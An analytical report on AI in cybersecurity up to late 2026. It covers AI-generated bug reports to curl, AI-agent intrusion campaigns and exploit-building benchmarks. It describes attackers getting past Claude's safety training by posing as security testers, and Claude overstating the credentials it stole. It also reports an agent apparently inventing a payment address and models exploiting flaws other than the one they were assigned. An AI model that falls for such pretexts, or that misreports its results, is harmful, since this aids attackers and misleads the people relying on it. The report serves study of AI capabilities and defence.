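Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that the invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026. AI was still involved to some extent in every one of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before October, but the reports now often came with a reproducer, a script or input that triggers the problem. Making one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two".

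Reproducers probably explain part of the improvement, since a sender with a working reproducer can't have invented the whole bug. But Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March, the month after the payments ended, and the models were improving too. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk in the hope of money, but it can't explain why good reports became so much more common. By May, curl was receiving reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026 mentions about ten a day.

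### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

AI reports are now most often wrong about whether a bug puts anyone at risk. A reproducer can't prove that it does, because it shows only that the program misbehaves.

In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

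41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. This fits prediction 3, that a partial check lets some wrong output pass. The gap may look wider than it is, because curl had just raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg also says that human reporters are bad at telling vulnerabilities from other problems.

Other tests of AI tools on curl had similar results. A Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on the code in a project with OpenAI. The project produced 22 issues, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's newsletter of June 12, 2026. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes a more successful run by AISLE in August.

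| Reports to curl | Number | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty programme, 2019 to late 2024 | 477 | 73 (15%) |
| All reports, first half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 | 1 at first count |
| AISLE, August 2026 | 29 | 6 by early September |
| Anthropic's scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) |

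The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Trail of Bits listed issues of every severity and AISLE's reports came from software that other tools had already searched. Still, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities in 2026 was close to what people achieved before 2025. The reports that weren't confirmed changed more, and most of them now describe real bugs.

Experts often disagree about severity too. In late 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA scored a curl flaw 9.1 out of 10, which counts as critical, although curl's own team had rated it low. Stenberg asked for 5.3, and within ninety minutes the agency changed the score to 3.4 without explanation.

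Maintainers sometimes agree that a memory error is real but decide that it isn't a security problem. In 2017, PHP's developers stopped treating memory corruption in unserialize() as a vulnerability, because programmers were never supposed to give the function untrusted data. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how the firm later had Claude study about 20 old flaws in the function and search for more. A model rewarded for every crash would be rewarded for finding bugs there that a sanitizer confirms but PHP's policy doesn't count as vulnerabilities.

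Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones. His slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000. That's about 9 cents to produce each finding and $36 to review it, not counting any fixes. Contrast Security sells security tools, so it has an interest in making raw scans look expensive, but even a much faster review would cost far more than the scan.

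Many people run the same tools on the same code, so maintainers also have to deal with duplicate reports. Stenberg gives no rate for these. A duplicate can help outsiders by supporting the first report, as Wiz's find supported Calif's, but a maintainer has to read both to learn that they describe one flaw.

### Memory errors and logic errors

Prediction 2 is about the stages of an attack, but the same reasoning applies to kinds of flaw. AI should learn to find memory errors, which a sanitizer can catch, before it learns to find logic errors.

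The dates seem to fit the forecast. Big Sleep and o3 found memory errors in 2024 and 2025, while most of the flaws that people reported to curl in 2026 were of other kinds. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities that year, of which 14 (17%) came from mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. Among all of curl's known flaws at the end of 2024, that share was about 40%.

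According to curl's own record, one of the 2026 flaws arose when a program switched between proxies, which are servers that pass on a user's traffic. Curl could send the second proxy the login data meant for the first. Another flaw, listed in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026042955* (2026), made curl ignore a requirement to encrypt a connection, and neither flaw would cause a crash.

But fuzzers had been running on curl for years before language models arrived, so its developers had probably already fixed most of the easily triggered memory errors. AI tools may find mainly logic errors in curl because those are what's left, even if memory errors are easier for them to find. The shift from 40% to 17% would then reflect the state of curl's code rather than the order in which models learned.

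Several cases also don't fit the predicted order. The Linux flaw was a memory error, but o3 found it by reading the code, without the crash check that is supposed to make such errors easy to find. In the same months of 2025, XBOW was reporting flaws in websites, where crashes matter little. AI tools were still finding memory errors when they turned to logic flaws. The PHP flaws surfaced in October 2026, as did one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, another use of freed memory.

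Logic errors can also be checked. Stenberg notes that AI tools can spot code that doesn't do what its comments say, and that they can draw on the rules of the protocols curl uses. The comments and the rules both provide a standard to compare the code with. A reproducer can then demonstrate the flaw, for instance by showing login data arriving at the wrong proxy. Memory errors are still easier to check, because one sanitizer covers thousands of them, while someone has to write a reproducer for each logic error. But the difference is smaller than it seems when bugs are compared only by whether they cause a crash.

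### Published successes

Companies that sell AI or security tools have little reason to publish searches that found nothing. Google Project Zero described one successful run in detail when it reported the SQLite flaw, but didn't say how many code changes Big Sleep examined without finding a flaw. Many of the favourable verdicts on Mythos Preview come from companies that Anthropic chose as partners. Published finds can prove that a model can find a certain kind of flaw, but not how often it succeeds. Their number is growing partly because more effort is going into the search.

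Competitors sometimes report what a company's tools missed. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. AISLE's system then found six flaws that these two tools, among the best, had missed. AISLE had an obvious interest in announcing its rivals' failure, but the episode is still informative.

Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, independently confirms that AISLE's work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found there. He also credits the skilled people who review what the tools produce, so the total reflects their work as well as the model's.

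The curl project is the best available check on company reports, because Stenberg publishes the failures as well as the successes. Since October 26, 2026, the project has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so anyone can count the rejected ones (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). But curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world. Stenberg expects projects that have never run an AI scan to find a huge number of flaws when they do, so hit rates on curl are probably lower than on ordinary software.

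## 2025 to 2026: intrusions carried out with AI agents

Outsiders can rarely confirm that an AI broke into a company, whereas a maintainer can confirm a reported software flaw by running the code. Victims of break-ins seldom publish their records, and attackers hide theirs. Most of the evidence comes from AI developers, who can see what attackers ask their models to do, and from the security companies and government agencies that investigate break-ins.

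### Two campaigns in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its agent Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, threatening to publish stolen data unless they paid. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, the services staff use to connect to a company's network from outside, and that people were still directing the work.

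In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign with much less human involvement. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

The attackers built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. They got past the model's safety training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences.

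People chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks almost unaided. It then looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them by checking whether the target sent a signal back. A person had to approve the move from testing to attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and access keys, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People approved access to particularly sensitive systems and made the final decision on which data to take.

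The 80% to 90% estimate is rough because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and could see only what passed through Claude. It may have missed human work done elsewhere, such as building the software that ran the attacks. The estimate also measures effort rather than importance, and ten minutes spent deciding whether to attack may matter more than hours of scanning.

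### Passwords that didn't work

Claude often overstated its findings. It sometimes reported obtaining passwords or keys that didn't work, or presented public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Both mistakes support prediction 3, that AI produces wrong output where the check is only partial, but the mistakes about stolen documents fit it more directly, because a document's value has no quick check. A password can be checked by trying it, and Claude tried many during the campaign, yet its false claims about passwords still reached the attackers, much as invented crashes reached curl's maintainers. Models also make false claims in many other kinds of work. Anthropic published no error rates for checked and unchecked stages, which would be needed to show that missing checks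 caused Claude's false claims.

JadePuffer, a ransomware attack, had a similar mix of successes and mistakes. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) The AI agent behind it rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address it gave, and it encrypted the data in a way that didn't allow recovery. An exploit that fails usually produces an error at once, while a wrong payment address causes no trouble until somebody tries to pay. Verifier's law would predict this pattern, though this is only one case.

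By 2026, some attackers had added their own checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys left in the code. The criminals tested the keys and passwords they collected before using or selling them. Another group had its agents' findings retested for working access before including them in a report.

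This is generate-and-check on live targets, so a fall in false claims between 2025 and 2026 would not by itself be evidence of learning.

### Stages of attack in three campaigns

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted the 2026 cases in its report. The table includes two of them: a Russian espionage operation and a French-speaking hacktivist's attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks.

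| Stage | Chinese espionage, 2025 | Russian espionage, 2026 | Hacktivist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People | The hacktivist |
| Reconnaissance | Claude, almost unaided | AI identified email systems and built lists of people to deceive | AI agents |
| Finding flaws and building exploits | Claude, with approval before an attack | AI helped build the tools | Claude helped build an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw |
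| Tricking people | Not described | AI ran the phishing, and people refined its instructions | Not described |
| Moving through a network | Claude, with approval for sensitive systems | AI, under a person's direction | Little detail |
| Staying hidden | Little detail | AI rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Backdoor hidden among font files |
| Stealing data | Claude, with approval of what to take | AI extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes | AI agents took about 140,000 records from one platform |

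The table offers little support for the predicted order. AI took part in nearly every stage, including phishing and staying hidden, which were predicted to come last. The accounts also contain little about gaining higher privileges, the stage where success can be checked most clearly. Where that stage is described, attackers often reused stolen passwords or keys, which takes less skill than exploiting a flaw.

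There is no good check on whether an intrusion will stay hidden, so the Russian operation created a narrower one. Its agents tested malware against known security products and kept changing it until none of them detected it. This check is fast and repeatable, but it covers only those products. The operation also used phishing and stole mail from at least eight organisations. Anthropic doesn't report how many messages failed, so it's unclear whether the AI was persuasive or simply sent a lot of messages.

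Another case fits the forecast better. A Chinese-speaking group that included two university students had agents search for flaws in security products. The agents wrote exploits, tested them on laboratory copies of the products and revised them until they worked, even while the group's members were away. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The agents had more freedom in this work, where they could fail privately and try again, than in live break-ins, where the members were more involved.

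But the same group also let agents collect public military and government documents, summarise them and score their value without supervision, which is work that is hard to check. The group may have decided how closely to supervise each task by how much harm a mistake could do, since a poor summary does an attacker little harm while a clumsy break-in can expose the whole operation.

This also makes it hard to interpret the human approvals in the other cases. In its 2026 cases, Anthropic found people still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from what they found and reviewing results. This fits the forecast, because these tasks are hard to check. But they also involve the decisions that attackers care about most, which people might keep for themselves even if AI could make them well.

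A larger set of cases has the same problem. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 84.4% had used AI to avoid detection and only 6.5% to move through a network. If attackers used AI most for the tasks it did best, this would be almost the reverse of the order the forecast predicts. But disguising malware is a coding task that attackers can request before attacking anyone, and they need help moving through a network only after they have broken in.

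The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their score rates how worrying an account's activity is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

### The rise in autumn 2026

On November 3, 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a real prospect. Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that software companies were fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This need not contradict what the experts had seen, because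 attackers can use AI to exploit old weaknesses or to do what they previously did by hand.

The NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), it said the AI tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. It attributed the low cost largely to freely available attack software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

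On December 5, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-assisted campaigns against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure since at least October. It did not identify any victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had reported "numerous" incidents, but it did not give a number or separate attempts from break-ins. CISA said the attackers were using the same tactics against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more organisations at once.

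Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a free AI tool for security testing that came out in July 2026. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) gives figures for two campaigns that used it:

- A group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several of the attacks, it went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours.
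- Vapor Panda, a group based in China, targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

The European Commission is one of the few named victims. It detected the first signs of an attack on October 22 and later confirmed that the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool. The attack disrupted payroll and other staff services for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). But the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of what the attackers could do.

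Japan has the most detailed figures. Businesses there reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between October 1 and 16, compared with 303 in all of September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily average rose from about 10 reports to about 52. Businesses reported 1,256 cases in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

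*Double Trouble* (2026), from Nippon.com, describes many of the Japanese attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's figures don't separate AI-assisted attacks from others. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), also from Nippon.com, reports that many more breaches were happening through suppliers. If every customer of a hacked supplier files a report, a single intrusion can add dozens to the total, so the figures could overstate the number of separate attacks. They could still be too low as a count of all breaches, because they leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

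### The dispute over the evidence

The complaint that Anthropic's reports lack technical detail applies most strongly to its report on the 2025 espionage campaign. That report names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other companies could look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore have to trust Anthropic on the number of intrusions and on how much Claude did. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained in September 2026 that the company keeps making claims that "cannot be verified".

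This criticism applies less to the 2026 report, which includes indicators for several cases. Anthropic also notes that Microsoft had published an account in July of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that the Russian operation used. But independent evidence of an attack doesn't confirm how much of it AI carried out, because only the model's developer has the conversations.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) accept that the 2025 campaign was mostly automated. They note that its tools were unsophisticated and largely open source, and that other analysts thought what was new was how it combined them and the volume of attacks. They also suggest that some of the AI companies' warnings about dangerous models are marketing, since the companies need investors to believe in their products. Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities, but also a reason to play down crimes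 committed with it, so its interests don't clearly bias the reports in one direction.

Routine break-ins by AI would still be a gain in ability, because most human attackers also use known methods. The objection to the forecast that AI attacks are faster and cheaper but not novel is therefore weaker than it may seem. But these break-ins are poor evidence that the gain came from training on tasks with checkable results, because a model could have learned the same methods from published guides and old exploits.

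### Why incident counts are a weak test

The number of attacks depends on which models and tools attackers can get. None of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved the company's most capable models, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. ARTEX had been available for about two months when the NCSC's "marked rise" began, so the release of a convenient tool could explain much of the increase even if the models had stopped improving. Neither the tool's developers nor GitHub could easily reverse its spread. The Hacker News reported that 7,596 new ARTEX control pages appeared online between the tool's disappearance from GitHub on October 8 and late November, although some belonged to researchers and security testers.

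The number of attacks also depends on motive. A spy agency may attack more ministries during a war, and criminals may turn to AI because it has made small victims worth the effort. When each attempt takes little effort, attackers may also try harder targets, so their success rate can fall while their ability improves. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets (33%), while Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than 5% of its targets. Vapor Panda may have tried many well-defended organisations for this reason, and success is defined differently in the two counts, so the rates don't show that the hacktivist's AI was better.

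Investigators are also more likely to notice clumsy attackers. The NCSC considers current AI attacks noisy and easy to detect, and Axios reports that early attackers often left servers exposed or prompts in their malware. Such mistakes also reveal that an attacker used AI. A careful attacker with a private model might escape notice or look like a skilled human. The known cases may therefore understate how often attackers use AI and how well it can stay hidden, which would make the predicted order look more accurate than it is.

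The NCSC had earlier forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would stay involved. In the campaigns documented so far, people chose the targets and supervised the agents, but it is less clear how skilled they had to be. Even the two students in the Chinese-speaking group were training for this kind of work, and one had interned at a security company.

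To test prediction 2 against real attacks, investigators would need to know how often the same model tried and failed at each stage. AI developers could count some of these failures from their own records. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable and new, so investigators can't use them to estimate a typical failure rate.

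## 2026: turning known bugs into working exploits

Reports of real break-ins rarely show how often an AI tried a step and failed. Researchers can count those failures in laboratory tests, and in 2026 they built several tests of one step, turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

### Why a crash is far from an exploit

A crash shows that an input can make a program misuse its memory. An attacker needs the program to keep running and do what they choose. They usually have to learn where things are in memory, find a way to read and write there at will, and then divert the program to their own instructions. Modern software defends against each of these steps. For instance, it puts code and data at random addresses, and Chrome keeps a web page's objects in a sandbox, a walled-off area of memory. A mistake at any point may crash the program again.

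*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in Chrome. The input that revealed the flaw crashed only a debugging version of V8, while the ordinary version reported a harmless error. With the usual defences switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a variant that read memory it shouldn't, extended this to reading any memory in the process, and finally ran a command of its own. It could no longer do this once the defences were switched back on.

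A program can still check both crashes and working exploits quickly and objectively. It confirms a crash by comparing the flawed and repaired versions of the software, as CyberGym does. It confirms an exploit by checking for a secret that only the attacker's own code could read.

### A ladder of sixteen checks

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) added checks for the steps in between. It uses 41 flaws in V8, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each. The model gets the source code, a short description and the repair, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action, and all of V8's usual defences are on. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of three models reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

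| Tier | What the model has to show | Checks | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | It can run the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | It can trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | It can control memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| 2 | It can locate or control memory outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | It can divert the program or run its own code | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

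For the middle tiers, the grader typically puts a random number somewhere in memory, and the exploit must fetch it. The grader repeats the test three times, each with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. None of the 429 attempts that contained a fixed address earned credit.

Mythos Preview reached tier 1 on 18 flaws and ran its own code on all of them. GPT-5.5 diverted the program on one flaw but could run its own code only when it used Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Lee and Brumley count one such success, while The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports two, based on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The six other models never got past tier 3.

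In one case, Mythos Preview carried out a plan that Lee had discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. But running code in V8 gives an attacker control of roughly one browser tab, not the whole computer. Lee and Brumley also warn against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks, where the attacker may not know the exact software version and has to avoid detection.

### ExploitGym, with defences off and on

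ExploitGym covers more software but has no ladder. Its 898 tasks use real flaws, with 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of Linux. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to run code that it shouldn't be able to run and use that code to fetch a random flag. A second AI agent then reads the record to judge whether the attack used the intended flaw.

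With defences off, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits (17%), GPT-5.5 produced 120 (13%), GPT-5.4 produced 54 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 15. No model could score 100%, because some of the flaws can't be exploited. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that probably 60% to 70% of them are exploitable, so Mythos Preview solved roughly a quarter of the possible tasks.

The two best models captured more flags than this, 226 and 210. In the additional cases, they exploited a different flaw from the one assigned, often a more useful one they found while studying it. Counting flags therefore overstates their success at the assigned task, but not their ability to break into the programs.

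Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with standard defences turned on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved, GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 on 3 of 54.

The two best models solved about the same share of V8 tasks as of tasks on ordinary programs (21% for Mythos Preview and 14% to 15% for GPT-5.5), although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as much harder. Both did worse on the kernel, where Mythos Preview solved 6% and GPT-5.5 solved 11%. Other running processes make the kernel's memory hard to predict, and a kernel crash gives little information about what went wrong. Success on all these tasks is checked with a flag, so the final check can't explain the lower kernel scores, but the poor feedback during the task might.

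### Crashes and exploits from the same repairs

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested separately whether models could trigger a crash and whether they could build an exploit, using the same N-days (flaws that the software's makers have already disclosed). They gave Anthropic's models recent security fixes, 18 for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel, and asked for attacks on the unrepaired versions. For Windows, the models had to work without source code. A Firefox exploit had to read a random secret from outside the engine's sandbox, and a Windows exploit had to give an ordinary account full control.

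| Flaws | Opus 4.8: crashes | Opus 4.8: exploits | Mythos Preview: crashes | Mythos Preview: exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 in Firefox | 11 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| 21 in Windows | 15 | 0 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview triggered only three more flaws than Opus 4.8 in each set, but it was far better at turning the crashes into exploits. The eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each.

An earlier Anthropic test showed a larger gap between models. *Firefox 147*, a summary of that test, reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code in 72.4% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 0.8%. On CyberGym, which checks only for the right crash, the same models scored 83% and 67% (*Section 3*). The Firefox test left out the browser's outer defences. Anthropic also scored it without the top two bugs, so a few easy bugs may account for many of the successes.

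Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-Bench with 12 smart-contract attacks that became public after the models' training data ended. Given eight tries at each, only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12. It stole a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The amount stolen is a finer measure than the number of successes, but a single contract holding a lot of money can make a small improvement look large.

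### Kimi K3 and later models

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, covers Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July with plans to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which a month earlier had been the downloadable model most capable at hacking. But Kimi K3 didn't manage to use any of the 41 flaws to run its own code, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar limit. On the hardest tasks in that assessment, the model made progress in studying flaws but never produced a confirmed attack.

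In October, Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Low scores for future open models may therefore reflect a developer's choice.

The best closed models kept improving. Mythos 5, released in June, scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on exploit development, according to its system card, as quoted by Epoch AI. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September, matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on its hacking tests and is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

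OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0% on a new version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from published exploits for the old ones. ExploitBench uses random values so that a model can't copy a fixed address, but a model can still remember a method, and Lee and Brumley saw models draw on known techniques. Memory of published exploits can't be the whole explanation, though, because Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

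Later ExploitGym scores aren't comparable with the original ones. GPT-5.5 solved 13% of the tasks in the two-hour test, but Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 25.95% for the same model and 39.5% for a version specialised in security. Astra's 42.4% is 29.4 percentage points above the 13% score but only 2.9 points above the specialised version's.

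### Was the Mythos leap exaggerated?

Sceptics argued in spring 2026 that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos Preview could do, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good on many tests and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of building exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

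Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement to how people compared the models. Some used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which did perform similarly to GPT-5.5. Many tests were also too easy to show a difference, since both models scored near the maximum.

The seven-month lead depends heavily on a few tests, and Anthropic was involved in most of them. It helped develop SCONE-Bench and ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, although ExploitBench's creators verified the results. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions on ExploitGym, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts. Claude was also the only judge of whether Mythos Preview had used the intended flaw. In a check of 58 attacks, Claude's verdicts matched human verdicts on all but two, where Claude was too lenient.

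These problems could affect Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, but they are unlikely to explain why it produced ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6. In the government testers' work, the most capable models averaged 20 flaws out of 41, which also supports the ExploitBench result.

The sceptics' case is stronger for finding flaws, because the search for them was also much better funded. Epoch AI knows of no test of this skill that is still hard enough to separate the best models. It thinks the improvement may be mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Building exploits helps reduce false alarms, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real.

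On Epoch AI's trend, other developers would have caught up with Mythos Preview around November. But in July, OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, using about a third as much output. At least on this test, Mythos Preview's leap looks more like the start of faster progress than a one-off by a single company.

### Why exploits came late and then quickly

By 2025, programs could already check exploits, as flags had long done for CTF tasks, and models were finding and triggering real flaws. Yet Cheng and colleagues report that the strongest models of February 2026 "could only barely develop exploits", even in simulations with most defences off. By May, one model could exploit almost half of ExploitBench's flaws with the defences on, and by September another had a perfect score.

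The checks had hardly changed, so something else must have set the timing. This counts against the idea that checkability alone determines when AI masters a task. It is weaker evidence against prediction 2, that AI masters better-checked stages earlier, because finding memory flaws and building exploits rank equally in the predicted order. A defender of the law can say that exploits came later because they are harder to build, but that explains the delay by difficulty rather than checkability.

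The number of steps may explain why progress looked so sudden. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete about 11% of exploits. If it improves to 95% per step, it will complete about 60%. A test that checks only the final result would show a leap, even if the model had improved fairly steadily at each step.

On ExploitBench's ladder, Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 at every tier except the easiest, where both reached all 41 flaws. This fits the explanation, but the improvement was very uneven. GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and escaped the sandbox on 2 of them. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 of 35, and Opus 4.7 on none of 12. Much of the leap therefore came from one difficult stage, although that stage may itself contain many small steps.

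Long chains of steps could also delay learning. In training like Xiaomi's, a model makes 16 attempts at each task and learns nothing if all of them fail. The chance of at least one success is 1.6% if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, and 56% if each has a 5% chance. A model could therefore make almost no progress on exploits for a long time, then improve quickly once better general skills had produced enough successes to learn from. This pattern would fit the law if the law included the condition that a model needs some early successes, which the history of fuzzing also suggests. This explanation assumes that developers trained their models on exploits, and it doesn't establish whether Mythos Preview's skills came from such training.

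More time did little to make up for lower ability. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing exploits, but Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. On ExploitBench, failures didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. By Lee and Brumley's averages, Mythos Preview needed 63 turns to reach the faulty code, 139 to gain some control inside the sandbox and 206 to get beyond it. These figures don't support their claim that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the last, which they give as another reason more turns wouldn't have helped.

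One result looks like an effect of checkability. Flaws in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns a page's code into machine instructions, rarely cause a crash. They make the compiler produce wrong instructions, which a sanitizer doesn't detect. The publicly available models never gained control of memory through these flaws, but they did through others that crash more readily. Mythos Preview, given the same checks, built full exploits for both kinds, so the lack of a crash didn't make these flaws impossible to exploit. Lee and Brumley think the weaker models couldn't follow how the compiler's many stages affect one another.

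### Partial credit as a training signal

The ladder gives exploitation the continuous reward that Wei lists as his fifth property. Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing an exploit, but would have scored zero on a test that checked only for the final flag. If prediction 4 is right and better checks bring faster gains, models should learn to build exploits sooner when trained with the ladder than with the flag alone.

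Lee and Brumley recommend their checks for training, partly because the same submission always gets the same verdict under the same random settings, which an AI judge can't guarantee. But they didn't train a model, so they haven't tested whether the ladder speeds up learning. They published the ladder a month after Mythos Preview came out, so it can't explain that leap unless Anthropic already had something similar.

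With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws on ExploitBench, where it could ask the grader for its progress at any time. On ExploitGym, where only the final flag confirmed success, it exploited 17 of 185. This comparison doesn't settle whether the progress checks helped, because ExploitBench also supplied the patch, counted the best of three runs, and used flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected to be exploitable.

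Lee and Brumley also tried reminding models to submit partial work after fifty turns without asking for a grade, to keep going if they stopped early, and to finish up near the end. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because of technical failures, and Mythos Preview's full exploits fell from 18 to 16. The reminders changed how the models used their turns but gave them no lasting skills, so the results aren't evidence for or against prediction 4.

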